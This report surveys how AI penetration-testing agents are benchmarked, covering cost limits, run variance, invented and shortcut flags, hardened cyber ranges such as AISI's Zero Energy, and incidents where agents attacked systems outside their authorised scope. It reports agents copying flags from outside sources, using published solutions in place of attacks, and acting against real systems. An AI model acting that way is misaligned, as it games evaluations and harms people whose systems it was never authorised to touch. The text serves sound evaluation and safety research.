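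Agents working without a flag may also stop too soon. David and Gervais gave MAPTA the source code of ten popular open-source applications, and it reported 19 vulnerabilities in six of them at an average cost of $3.67 per application. The four assessments that found nothing cost between $1.73 and $2.11 each, while the most expensive, at $8.02, found one vulnerability. These figures, from the paper's own table, contradict its statement that some of the most expensive assessments found nothing. On the web tasks, where the agent knew that a flag existed, the failed attempts had been the expensive ones. When a cheap assessment finds nothing, we can't tell from its cost whether the application is sound or the agent gave up early.

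Published prices seldom include the cost of damage. Researchers can rebuild a practice target in minutes, but a company loses money when a test disables a working system. AISI's ranges also imposed no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. In a real company, staff would have to spend paid time responding to them.

AISI reported that a model working on a real system, AISI's own computing environment, found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by chaining five separate steps, using less than £150 in tokens. That was only a fraction of the project's total token spending, which AISI put at less than £1,000. Neither figure includes the labour of the people who worked alongside the model or the engineers who fixed the problem.

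### Why a limit goes out of date

In 2025 David and Gervais suggested stopping an attempt on a web task after about 40 tool calls, 300 seconds or $0.30. This was sensible for their agent MAPTA, whose median successful attempt cost $0.07. A year later, the average successful attempt by Codex with GPT-5.5 cost $0.435, so a $0.30 limit would have ended many attempts that went on to succeed. The time limit still suits GPT-5.5, whose median attempt took 54 seconds.

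David and Gervais based their limits on a strong negative correlation between cost and success (−0.61). Such a correlation is almost inevitable, because an attempt ends as soon as it succeeds while a failing one continues. Hard tasks also take longer and fail more often, as they acknowledge. To set a limit, a tester needs to know what happens to attempts that have already reached it. If an attempt still has a chance *q* of succeeding and a solve is worth *v*, it is worth continuing when

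*q* × *v* > expected further cost

All three quantities can change with a new model. According to AISI, many models stopped making progress early in a run until about November 2025, so a low limit had little effect on their results. Since then, the best models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Newer models also tend to need fewer tokens for tasks they can already solve, so an old limit may be more than enough for easy tasks but much too low for hard ones.

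Prices also change, and not always downwards. OpenAI charged 40 per cent more per token for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost a small fraction of what either Opus model did. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two new models had completed its hardest range. According to Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (2026), the fastest run cost about $50. Earlier in the year, a full 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 had cost about $85, and the model had not completed even the easier range, The Last Ones.

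## Repeated runs and what counts as success

An agent can break into a target on one attempt and fail on the next with the same model, scaffold and budget, so a single run is weak evidence of what it can do. According to *Agentic Security*, two customers of a penetration-testing system independently noticed this variation when they scanned the same code twice with the same model and got different numbers of findings.

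### Why identical runs diverge

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so a small early difference, such as which service the agent examines first, can lead to a different attack.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied how results vary between repeated runs of agents that repair software. They ran three models in two scaffolds on the same 500 tasks, ten times at each of two temperatures, or 60,000 runs in all. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. At a temperature of zero, a model should in theory always pick the likeliest token, but scores varied at least as much as at the higher temperature,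 because rounding in the servers' arithmetic and the way they batch requests still introduce small differences. The lower temperature also reduced DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent in one scaffold.

*Agentic Security* gives an upper limit on how often two runs can match exactly. If a run contains *L* random choices, and κ is the highest chance that any one of them comes out the same way twice, then

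P(two runs make all the same choices) ≤ κᴸ

With κ at 0.99 and 200 choices, the limit is 13 per cent. The paper concludes that removing choices, for example by giving routine steps to a fixed program, helps far more than lowering the temperature. The formula does not support this as a general rule, since halving the chance that each choice differs has almost the same effect as halving the number of choices. But it is probably good practical advice, because setting the temperature to zero achieved so little in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests. Having fewer choices may also help explain why CheckMate, with its library of prepared actions, was steadier than Claude Code.

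Two runs can reach the same result in different ways. In Erdem's 400-run study, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 56 times and went through the phases of the attack in a different order each time.

### Three ways to count

The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt. Researchers can estimate it more precisely by averaging several attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts. Reliable success is the share solved in all *k* attempts, which some papers write as pass^k.

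Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of solving a particular task, and its attempts are independent. Then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

chance of success in all *k* attempts = *p*ᵏ

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the second formula as part of a framework for measuring reliability. If *p* is one half, an agent succeeds at least once in five attempts 97 per cent of the time, but succeeds in all five only 3 per cent of the time.

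Researchers do not know *p*, so they estimate these chances from the attempts they have. Ten attempts at a task can be paired in 45 ways. If the agent succeeded in three of the ten, 24 of the pairs include at least one success and three include two. The estimates for two attempts are 53 per cent (24/45) for pass@2 and 7 per cent (3/45) for reliable success.

The choice of measure can change which model looks best. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test of 507 office tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 per cent of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but it solved an estimated 17.6 per cent in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 did best on that second measure, with 47.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt, and second on reliability. On coding tasks, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that scores fell by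 a factor of two to three when models had to solve a task in all three attempts rather than at least one.

### Two passes over the same 104 tasks

In results Dhakal and colleagues published in July 2026, Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 of the 104 web tasks in each of its two passes, but it solved only 59 in both. It solved another 11 only in the first pass and 11 only in the second, so it solved 81 at least once.

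If every task had the same independent chance of success, 70/104 or about 0.673, the expected numbers would be

solved twice = 104 × 0.673² ≈ 47

solved at least once = 104 × (1 − 0.327²) ≈ 93

| Result over two passes | Expected with equal chances | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Solved twice | 47 | 59 |
| Solved once | 46 | 22 |
| Never solved | 11 | 23 |

Codex solved 12 more tasks twice than equal chances would predict, and 12 fewer at least once. The two differences are the same size because they have the same cause, which is that some tasks are steadily easy for the agent and others steadily hard. If *pᵢ* is the chance of solving task *i*, the expected shares are

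solved twice = (mean of *pᵢ*)² + variance of *pᵢ*

solved at least once = 1 − (1 − mean of *pᵢ*)² − variance of *pᵢ*

A second attempt helps less when tasks differ more in difficulty. If every task had been equally likely to be solved, a second pass would have added 23 tasks to the first 70. It added 11, at about $2.50 each, compared with an average cost of $0.40 per solve. With GPT-5.5, Codex solved 96 tasks in each pass and 99 in total, so the second pass added three, at about $23 each. A tester who knew which tasks had failed could repeat only those and pay less, but on a real system nobody has a list of the weaknesses the agent missed.

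The pattern also appears with more attempts. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of tasks in a single attempt. If every task had been equally likely to be solved, it would have solved about 88 per cent at least once in five attempts and 0.5 per cent all five times. The actual figures were 52.9 and 15.5 per cent.

Task difficulty is a matter of degree, and two attempts at each task are too few to tell which tasks are easy and which are hard. An agent with an even chance of solving a task will succeed in both attempts a quarter of the time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2 attempted each of 507 office tasks 20 times. It solved 44 tasks every time, solved 386 some of the time, and never solved the other 77.

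Codex's two totals were identical partly by luck. With 22 tasks changing outcome between passes, the totals could easily have differed by four or five. Pi's two totals differed by 12 tasks. PentestGPT V2's lead of 5.2 points over plain Codex is about five tasks, so chance alone could explain it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even with 500 tasks, the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

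A score from several attempts should not be compared with a score from one. Codex solved 81 tasks in two passes that cost $55, while MAPTA solved 80 with the same model in a single run that cost $21.

### One target, 400 times

In a study published in May 2026, Erdem had each of four models attack the same machine 100 times. He cites a survey in which most studies ran each model between one and ten times. A full success meant breaking into all three of the machine's services.

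| Model | Full successes (of 100) | Most common failure | Runs in which it read the stored passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Gave up early (8) | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Service outage (39) | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Ran out of rounds (23) | 52 |
| qwen2.5-coder | 25 | Declared itself finished too soon (52) | 60 |

These failures need different remedies. Gemini stopped when its first scan suggested the machine was offline, although another kind of scan would have found it. Qwen also tended to stop too soon. In 49 runs, GPT-4o-mini broke into everything and then kept working until it reached the limit.

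Claude's score is a poor measure of the model because Anthropic's servers returned errors in 42 of its runs. Claude succeeded in all of the other 58, so it may have been the most consistent of the four. But slow, difficult runs had more time to hit a server error, so the 58 may have been unusually smooth.

The comparison has other flaws. Erdem used small or older models, gave them unequal amounts of history, and mistakenly ran Claude at a temperature of 1.0 while running the others at 0.3. The scaffold also prompted agents to move on when they stayed too long in one phase of the attack, so the success rates partly reflect that help. Results on such an easy machine may not carry over to other targets.

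Even the ranking of the models depends on what counts as breaking in. To succeed against the file service, an agent only had to list the files, one of which contained passwords. Ranking the models by how often they read those passwords would reverse the order.

The study is still useful because it shows what repetition does on a single target, without differences between tasks affecting the results. Qwen, the least reliable model, succeeded in 25 per cent of its runs. If runs are independent, it would get in at least once in ten attempts 94 per cent of the time. Gemini had the highest success rate, at 85 per cent, but would succeed in all ten attempts only 20 per cent of the time.

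Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each model and target. That gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, compared with about 10 points for 100 runs.

### Invented flags

All these measures depend on the evaluator being able to recognise a success. In their April 2026 comparison, Peng and colleagues found that eight of the 13 specialised systems reported a flag that was not real. Their table of cases covers six of these systems and 28 of the 286 system-task pairings. The other two seem to have invented a flag only after the researchers switched them to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, so a stronger model does not necessarily solve the problem.

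Most of the agents had misread something on the target. One website's front page contained an encoded joke that decoded to text in the format of a flag, and three systems reported it as the answer. In another run, a system called SickHackShark found the right combination of weaknesses and sent test text through it. When the website displayed that text, the agent mistook it for the flag and stopped one step short of succeeding.

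In other cases the scaffold caused the error. Two systems searched the model's output for any text in the format of a flag, and they treated a placeholder in the model's explanation as an answer, though in at least one case the model had not treated it as one. Designers can fix this with a stricter check, but Peng and colleagues doubt that designers can entirely prevent agents from misreading text on a target.

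Peng and colleagues accepted only the exact flag they had planted, so a flag the agent made up counted as a failure. If an agent made the same mistake in a real test, there would be no planted flag to check against. The client could receive a report of a break-in that never happened, or the test could end before the agent found the real weakness.

### Correct flags without the attack

A grader can also accept a correct flag that proves very little. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined how six models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, obtained 1,056 correct flags on 240 tasks. The researchers looked in each record for the point where the agent attacked the target and the point where the flag first appeared.

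| How the agent got the flag | Share of 1,056 flags |
|---|---|
| Carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning, as a human reviewer confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

The last group contains about 171 flags. In 151 cases the flag was exposed, for example in a file the agent could read without breaking in. In 17 the agent remembered the answer or looked it up. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target, so it found a written solution containing the flag in the contest organisers' public files.

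When Milner and colleagues required evidence of an executed attack, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 per cent (apparently percentage points, judging by the totals). These drops exaggerate the problem, since the requirement also excludes flags that an agent legitimately worked out without executing an attack. The labels are imperfect too. Two language models assigned them, and security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with 93.5 per cent of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7 per cent of the verdicts that no attack had been demonstrated. Still, the share of unsupported flags ranged from 8.6 per cent on one benchmark to 31.0 per cent on Cybench, so the same headline score can be much more trustworthy on one benchmark than on another.

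Open-ended work has no such check. *AgentLSD* (2026) points out that success there may depend on judgement, the style of the report or partial findings. A grader may accept a confident, well-organised account of a weakness without reproducing the attack.

### Tasks the model has seen before

A model may also score well because its training data included the test, which researchers call contamination. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, distinguish this from cheating, in which the agent looks up a solution during the test. To avoid both, they entered agents in five live competitions, whose tasks had no published solutions. The agents, which used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1, solved 6.3 per cent of the live tasks and 14.4 per cent of an established set from competitions between 2017 and 2023. Contamination may explain some of the gap, but the live tasks may also have been harder.

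When Lee and colleagues gave one agent access to web search, its score on the older tasks rose from 12.59 to 24.07 per cent. The logs showed 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. Once, it installed a public software package that contained the answers to the whole benchmark. Banning web search is an awkward remedy because human testers legitimately use it to read about techniques.

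Some evidence, however, counts against a large effect from memorised solutions. *AICrypto* (2025) compared models' results on 85 cryptography challenges that had official solutions online with their results on 65 that did not. The models did no better on those with online solutions and tended to do worse, though the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

Milner and colleagues' method would miss an important kind of contamination. An agent that remembers how to solve a task, and then carries out the attack, leaves the same record as one that worked out the method for itself. So their count, in which exposed flags outnumbered remembered or looked-up ones by about nine to one, doesn't show that contamination is now rare.

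The problem may grow as developers train agents on published solutions to old competitions. He and colleagues describe a model that gained 13.1 percentage points on three benchmarks after such training, and they call for standard rules to keep training tasks separate from test tasks. Without that separation, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from skill rather than familiarity with the test.

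### Which measure to use

A client usually pays for one test, so pass@1 on similar targets is the natural measure to start with. Reliability matters most when the client repairs a weakness and orders a second test. If the agent finds that weakness in only 60 per cent of runs, it will miss a failed repair 40 per cent of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence that the repair worked.

The client can run the agent several times and combine the findings, but this also collects more false reports. If each run independently has a 10 per cent chance of producing a false report, five runs have a 41 per cent chance of producing at least one. The client therefore needs to know the false-report rate as well as the success rate, but a benchmark that counts only correct flags does not measure false reports.

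Someone assessing the risk of an attack also needs to know how often at least one attempt succeeds, because an attacker can discard the failures. The better guide is therefore pass@k, with *k* set to the number of attempts the attacker could afford. This may overstate the danger on a defended system, because an early failure can alert the owner and make later attempts harder. An assessor should also ignore successes that came from an exposed flag or a published solution, unless the real target might have a similar shortcut.

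A score of zero is particularly easy to misread. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that when an agent fails every observed attempt, the standard estimate of pass@k is zero for every *k* the data allow, even though the true chance of success may be higher. If an agent succeeds 26 per cent of the time, about one in twenty sets of ten attempts will contain no successes.

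## What agents achieve on realistic networks

Even a carefully measured success rate applies only to targets like the ones tested. Most of those were puzzles built to be solvable. Unlike a puzzle, a real company's network has many machines and may have no way in. The company has staff who respond to attacks, and people depend on the network, so a mistake can do harm.

On a network with many machines, an agent has to decide where to look before it can attack anything, and most of what it finds is no use for an attack. An agent that knows a flag exists is right to keep trying, but a real system has no guaranteed way in, so the agent may be right to conclude that a machine is secure and stop. Finding a planted weakness is also weak evidence that the agent could find a new one, because the test's designer already had the planted one in mind.

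An agent can scan a practice target without restraint, but on a defended network a noisy scan may get it noticed and blocked. The possibility of harm also rules out some actions altogether. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that a large scan can disable a service much as a deliberate attack would, and that some common attacks can alter or delete data.

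Researchers have tried to get closer to these conditions. Jones (2025), one of that study's leaders, criticizes capture-the-flag benchmarks in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* for lacking the depth and complexity of real environments. AISI also found such tasks limited and turned to cyber ranges, as one of its researchers explains in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. The table compares a typical puzzle with two of AISI's ranges and the university network that Lin and colleagues used.

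| Target | Machines | Guaranteed way in | Defenders | Harm if something breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | Usually one | Yes | None | None |
| The Last Ones (AISI) | About 20, simulated | Yes, planted | Weak defences, no penalty for alarms | None |
| University network | About 8,000, in daily use | No | Real staff, who knew about the test | Real |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | A small simulated company | None planted | Automated controls only | None |

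### Professionals and agents at a university

Lin and colleagues compared ten professional testers with several agents on the computer science network of a large research university. The network had 12 subnetworks, five of them accessible only through a private connection. Most machines ran Unix-like systems, but there were also a few Windows machines and various smaller devices. The researchers planted nothing on it. The university scanned the network for weaknesses every month and had strict rules on installing updates. Lin and colleagues presented the study in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

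Each professional received $2,000, an account with student-level access, and four days to do about ten hours of work. The agents worked from the same kind of machine. Six were existing combinations of scaffold and model, and the seventh was ARTEMIS, a new system, in two versions.

In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and notes, and hands jobs to other agents, up to eight at a time in this study. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before the system submits it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the scaffold summarises the work, clears the context and starts a new session. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated its supervisor among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the jobs it handed out. Both ran for 16 hours, but the study counted only the first ten.

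The total score adds two numbers for each valid finding:

score = Σ (technical complexity + severity)

Severity runs from 1 point for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Technical complexity depends on how hard the weakness is to detect, *D*, and to exploit, *E*. It is *D* + *E* if the tester exploited the weakness and *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only confirmed its presence. For example, a critical weakness with *D* = 2 and *E* = 8 is worth 18 points if exploited and 8.4 if only confirmed.

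| Rank (of 15) | Tester | Submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Human | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Human | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
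| 13 | Human (lowest score) | 3 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second, beating nine of the ten professionals, and 82 per cent of its submissions were valid. Its rank does not depend much on the unusual scoring, since it would still have come second on severity alone, and third on complexity alone or on the number of valid findings. But it led the next human by 5.2 points, less than one critical finding earns for severity, and each version ran only once. Its complexity score also implies that it confirmed at least two of its nine valid findings without exploiting them.

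The human who placed first had already studied the public part of the network before the timed test began. Together, the professionals reported 49 distinct weaknesses, but most were found by only one or two people, and nobody found more than 13. A single test by any human or agent would therefore have missed most of the known weaknesses on this network.

### What the scaffold added

The existing agents did much worse than ARTEMIS. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early in reconnaissance, so all three found nothing. Codex and CyAgent, the agent supplied with the Cybench tasks, mostly reported weaknesses of the kind a scanner would find. Codex outscored only two of the humans.

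The choice of scaffold can evidently matter a great deal on a large network even when it makes no difference on puzzles. GPT-5 ran in five of these systems, including MAPTA and Incalmo. In the three that found anything, its score ranged from 19.4 in CyAgent to 53.2 in ARTEMIS. On Cybench's puzzles, it solved 48.6 per cent of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance.

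Much of ARTEMIS's advantage may have come from working longer. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS used the whole period. Lin and colleagues did not test ARTEMIS with its components removed one at a time, so the separate contributions of the task list, the parallel agents and the restarts are unknown. They plausibly attribute the gap between the two ARTEMIS versions to the strength of the models, but the rotation of supervisors could also have helped.

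### False reports, graphical interfaces and cost

ARTEMIS made many more false reports than the professionals did. The ten humans submitted 71 findings, and reviewers rejected two, one of them a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, and reviewers rejected seven, including one duplicate. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the server had sent it back to the login page. The server's reply looked like a success as text, but a person would have seen the login page on the screen. The module that reproduced findings evidently did not catch every such mistake.

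Graphical interfaces also caused ARTEMIS to miss a critical weakness. Eight of the ten professionals found it in a product controlled through a web page that showed a live picture of another computer's screen. ARTEMIS could not work with the picture, so it reported some minor configuration faults in the product and moved on. On an older server, however, its reliance on text helped. Modern browsers would not load the server's page because its encryption was outdated, and the humans gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

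To find out why ARTEMIS missed weaknesses that humans had found, Lin and colleagues gave its GPT-5 version hints about four of them. The hints had five levels of detail, from a full description down to just the name of the machine, and ARTEMIS had one attempt of up to two hours at each weakness with each level of hint. It found every weakness at least once but succeeded in only eight of the 20 attempts, including one of the four in which it was given only the machine's name. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS was limited by its ability to spot weaknesses, not its ability to exploit them.

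Koyalwar found the opposite on single websites, but both findings may be right, because a university network has far more to search. Still, one attempt per hint is weak evidence. ARTEMIS found one of the weaknesses when given only the machine's name, but missed it when given the most detailed hint.

The version of the agent that came second cost $59 an hour in model fees, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues derive from an average American tester's salary. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh, and only 55 per cent of its submissions were valid. The study's abstract mentions second place and the $18 figure close together, although they belong to different versions. Neither the $59 nor the $18 includes the cost of the people who supervised the agents. If each agent needs a professional watching it, even the cheaper version costs more per hour than the professional alone.

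### How realistic the university test was

The university network is realistic in size, and nobody planted a way in. But all the professionals found at least one critical weakness, so ways in were not rare. The result may not carry over to a bank or a well-defended company.

The test was much less realistic about defenders. The IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so working quietly gave human testers no advantage over a noisy agent. The test was also short, as most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The limited time probably favoured a system that can examine several machines at once, although a longer test might equally have given ARTEMIS time to return to what it had missed.

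Because the agents could have caused harm, a member of the research team watched each one throughout and could stop it, while someone from the IT department monitored the network. Lin and colleagues saw no unsafe or unauthorised actions. That is reassuring about this test, but it is not evidence that the agents could have worked safely without supervision.

The models are now old. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and later models have performed far better on simulated networks.

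### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Researchers can track that improvement on AISI's ranges because different models face the same network. Tests on the ranges are safer and easier to repeat than a test at a university, but until December 2026 AISI deliberately left a weak route in each range for the models to find.

The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, was unsolved at the start of 2026. In April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model later completed it in six of ten. It also reports three successes in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while gentic.news reports two. With so few attempts, differences of this size could easily be due to chance and are a poor basis for ranking the models.

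The newer Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had solved it, and the result showed that the model's progress extended beyond company networks. But both ranges had a planted attack route, and AISI calls The Last Ones small and weakly defended.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range tests whether a model can find and exploit an attack path in a network with a security-reviewed design and "no intentionally planted route to compromise".

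The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's NCSC helped review its design. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had separate corporate, management and research sections. It encrypted or signed its internal traffic, reserved a workstation for administrators and ran software that monitored individual machines for attacks. The models began on a machine with network access but no login details. Their goal was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, and AISI told them nothing else.

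| Model | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

(A fault in AISI's equipment, unrelated to the model, cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.)

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports contrasted this with the five months that AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would need. The median of 15.4 hours is also a better guide than the fastest run to how long the model normally takes.

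The model succeeded in all twelve runs. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do this about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the result is good evidence that the true rate on this network is above roughly 78 per cent. It is not evidence about the rate on other networks, because every run had the same target.

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges. A model can get a long way on a planted route by recognising familiar weaknesses, so AISI's earlier tests may have required less of this kind of research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol also had to do such research on Zero Energy and failed, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, a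 larger token budget or different instructions.

### What was missing from Zero Energy

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get the released versions to do. AISI also used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested from 10 to 13 November, as Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

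The range had automated defences but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and respond. A run of 15 or 42 hours would give such a team a good deal of time to do so. The team might shut off a machine or cancel a stolen login, forcing the model to recover, or it might notice nothing. Zero Energy therefore does not show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access.

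The models also started from a better position than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details. According to Thesis9, AISI describes this as "assumed compromise", in which an attacker already has a foothold. The result is strong evidence that the models could take over the network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they could have got in from outside.

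Several other conditions made the attack easier or the network less typical. AISI had turned off one of Windows's built-in protections for login details because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users, no cloud services and little of the old equipment that accumulates in a real company. An attacker therefore had less to search but also fewer forgotten machines and careless people to exploit. The agent's goal was also narrower than in a real penetration test, which would require it to find other weaknesses, judge how serious they are and report them.

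The models had no internet access, so they could not look up techniques as a human attacker would. AISI had good reason to be careful, because agents in one of its earlier tests had acted against real people, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts. AISI describes the results as a lower bound because it thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. That is fair for the models' ability on this range, but they might do worse on a defended network, where conditions would be harder in ways that a bigger budget might not fix.

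The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that these models' progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Its call for a response is sensible despite these caveats, because organisations have to prepare before anyone has tested the models under the worst conditions.

### How hard a "hardened" target is

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. However, it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

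In AISI's tests, the same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run, and AISI also calls that network hardened. Hardened networks vary widely in how well they are defended, which may explain the different results. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices, but it had one protection switched off, lacked recent updates and accidentally gave the models a head start. A model could well defeat a network like that and fail against one without those gaps. Differences in time or tokens might also explain the results, since GPT-6 Astra typically needed more than 42 hours on Zero Energy.

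Whether a target counts as "hardened" affects how a model's cyber ability is rated. OpenAI gives its highest rating, "Critical", to a model that, without human help, can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone. AISI considers that its results support this rating, especially on the second condition. The results do support the second condition if Zero Energy counts as a hardened target, but they provide much less support for the first, because Zero Energy is one simulated network and the first condition concerns many real systems.

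Irregular's scores on short, separate challenges help to explain why AISI needed a range at all.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor scored only six points apart on the short simulated network attacks, which had become too easy to show the difference between them. On Zero Energy, the successor solved every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

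The most informative scores in the table are those for evasion, the skill of getting past defences unnoticed. They barely changed between two models that otherwise differed enormously. Evasion would also matter most against a security team, which Zero Energy did not have. One set of challenges is not conclusive, but it gives a reason not to assume that success on an undefended range will carry over to a defended network.

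### Which limits have fallen

The best models can now complete long, unsupervised work on a network of several machines, at least when nobody interferes. In 2025, Codex gave up on the university network within 20 minutes. A year later, GPT-6 Astra typically worked on Zero Energy for more than 40 hours before succeeding.

The agents also do not need a planted route or a familiar weakness. Deng and colleagues argued that better models alone would not cure failures on long attacks. They expected three kinds of work to remain difficult: attacks that require invention, targets whose defenders set traps, and engagements that last for weeks. The Astra models' experiments and home-made tools are strong evidence against the first expectation. A newer model's success where an older one had failed completely also weakens the general argument. The other two expectations are untested, because Zero Energy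 had no defenders to set traps and no run lasted for weeks.

It is less clear whether agents have become better at judging the accuracy of their own findings. AISI could check success on Zero Energy against a single administrator's credential, whereas a client receives a list of findings and has to trust it. Between a fifth and a half of ARTEMIS's submissions were wrong or duplicated. Newer models may well have improved on that, but a range with one goal cannot measure the improvement. Nor can it measure whether they have become better at using graphical interfaces, which gave ARTEMIS trouble, or at working on live systems without damaging them.

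According to Thesis9, AISI plans to start some runs of the next Zero Energy from outside the network and others from inside it. That should show whether the models can break into the network as well as move around in it. Testing whether they can do so against active defenders would require adding a security team that does not know when the attack will come.

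## When an agent goes beyond what it was authorised to test

An agent that can take over a simulated company can do the same to a real one that nobody has authorised it to attack. This happened several times in 2026, during tests of what agents could do.

Besides the written instructions, human testers know that there is a contract, that going beyond it may be a crime, and whom to phone when they are unsure of the scope. An agent has only its training and the text in its context. It may misread the boundary, for instance by assuming that any machine it can reach is a permitted target. It may mistake a real system for part of an exercise, because evaluators build practice targets to look real. And when it runs out of permitted options, it may try forbidden ones instead of stopping.

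Stating the scope clearly helps, but the effect can fade quickly. Anthropic replayed one of its 2026 incidents from points near where Claude Mythos 5 had done something harmful, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of the replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns followed it. These replays began mid-attack, and an agent given the rule from the start may follow it better. But a penetration test can take hundreds of turns, so stating the rule once at the beginning is weak protection.

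### What happened in 2026

In July, Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its models' test runs, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

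All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic also did not tell them which systems they could attack.

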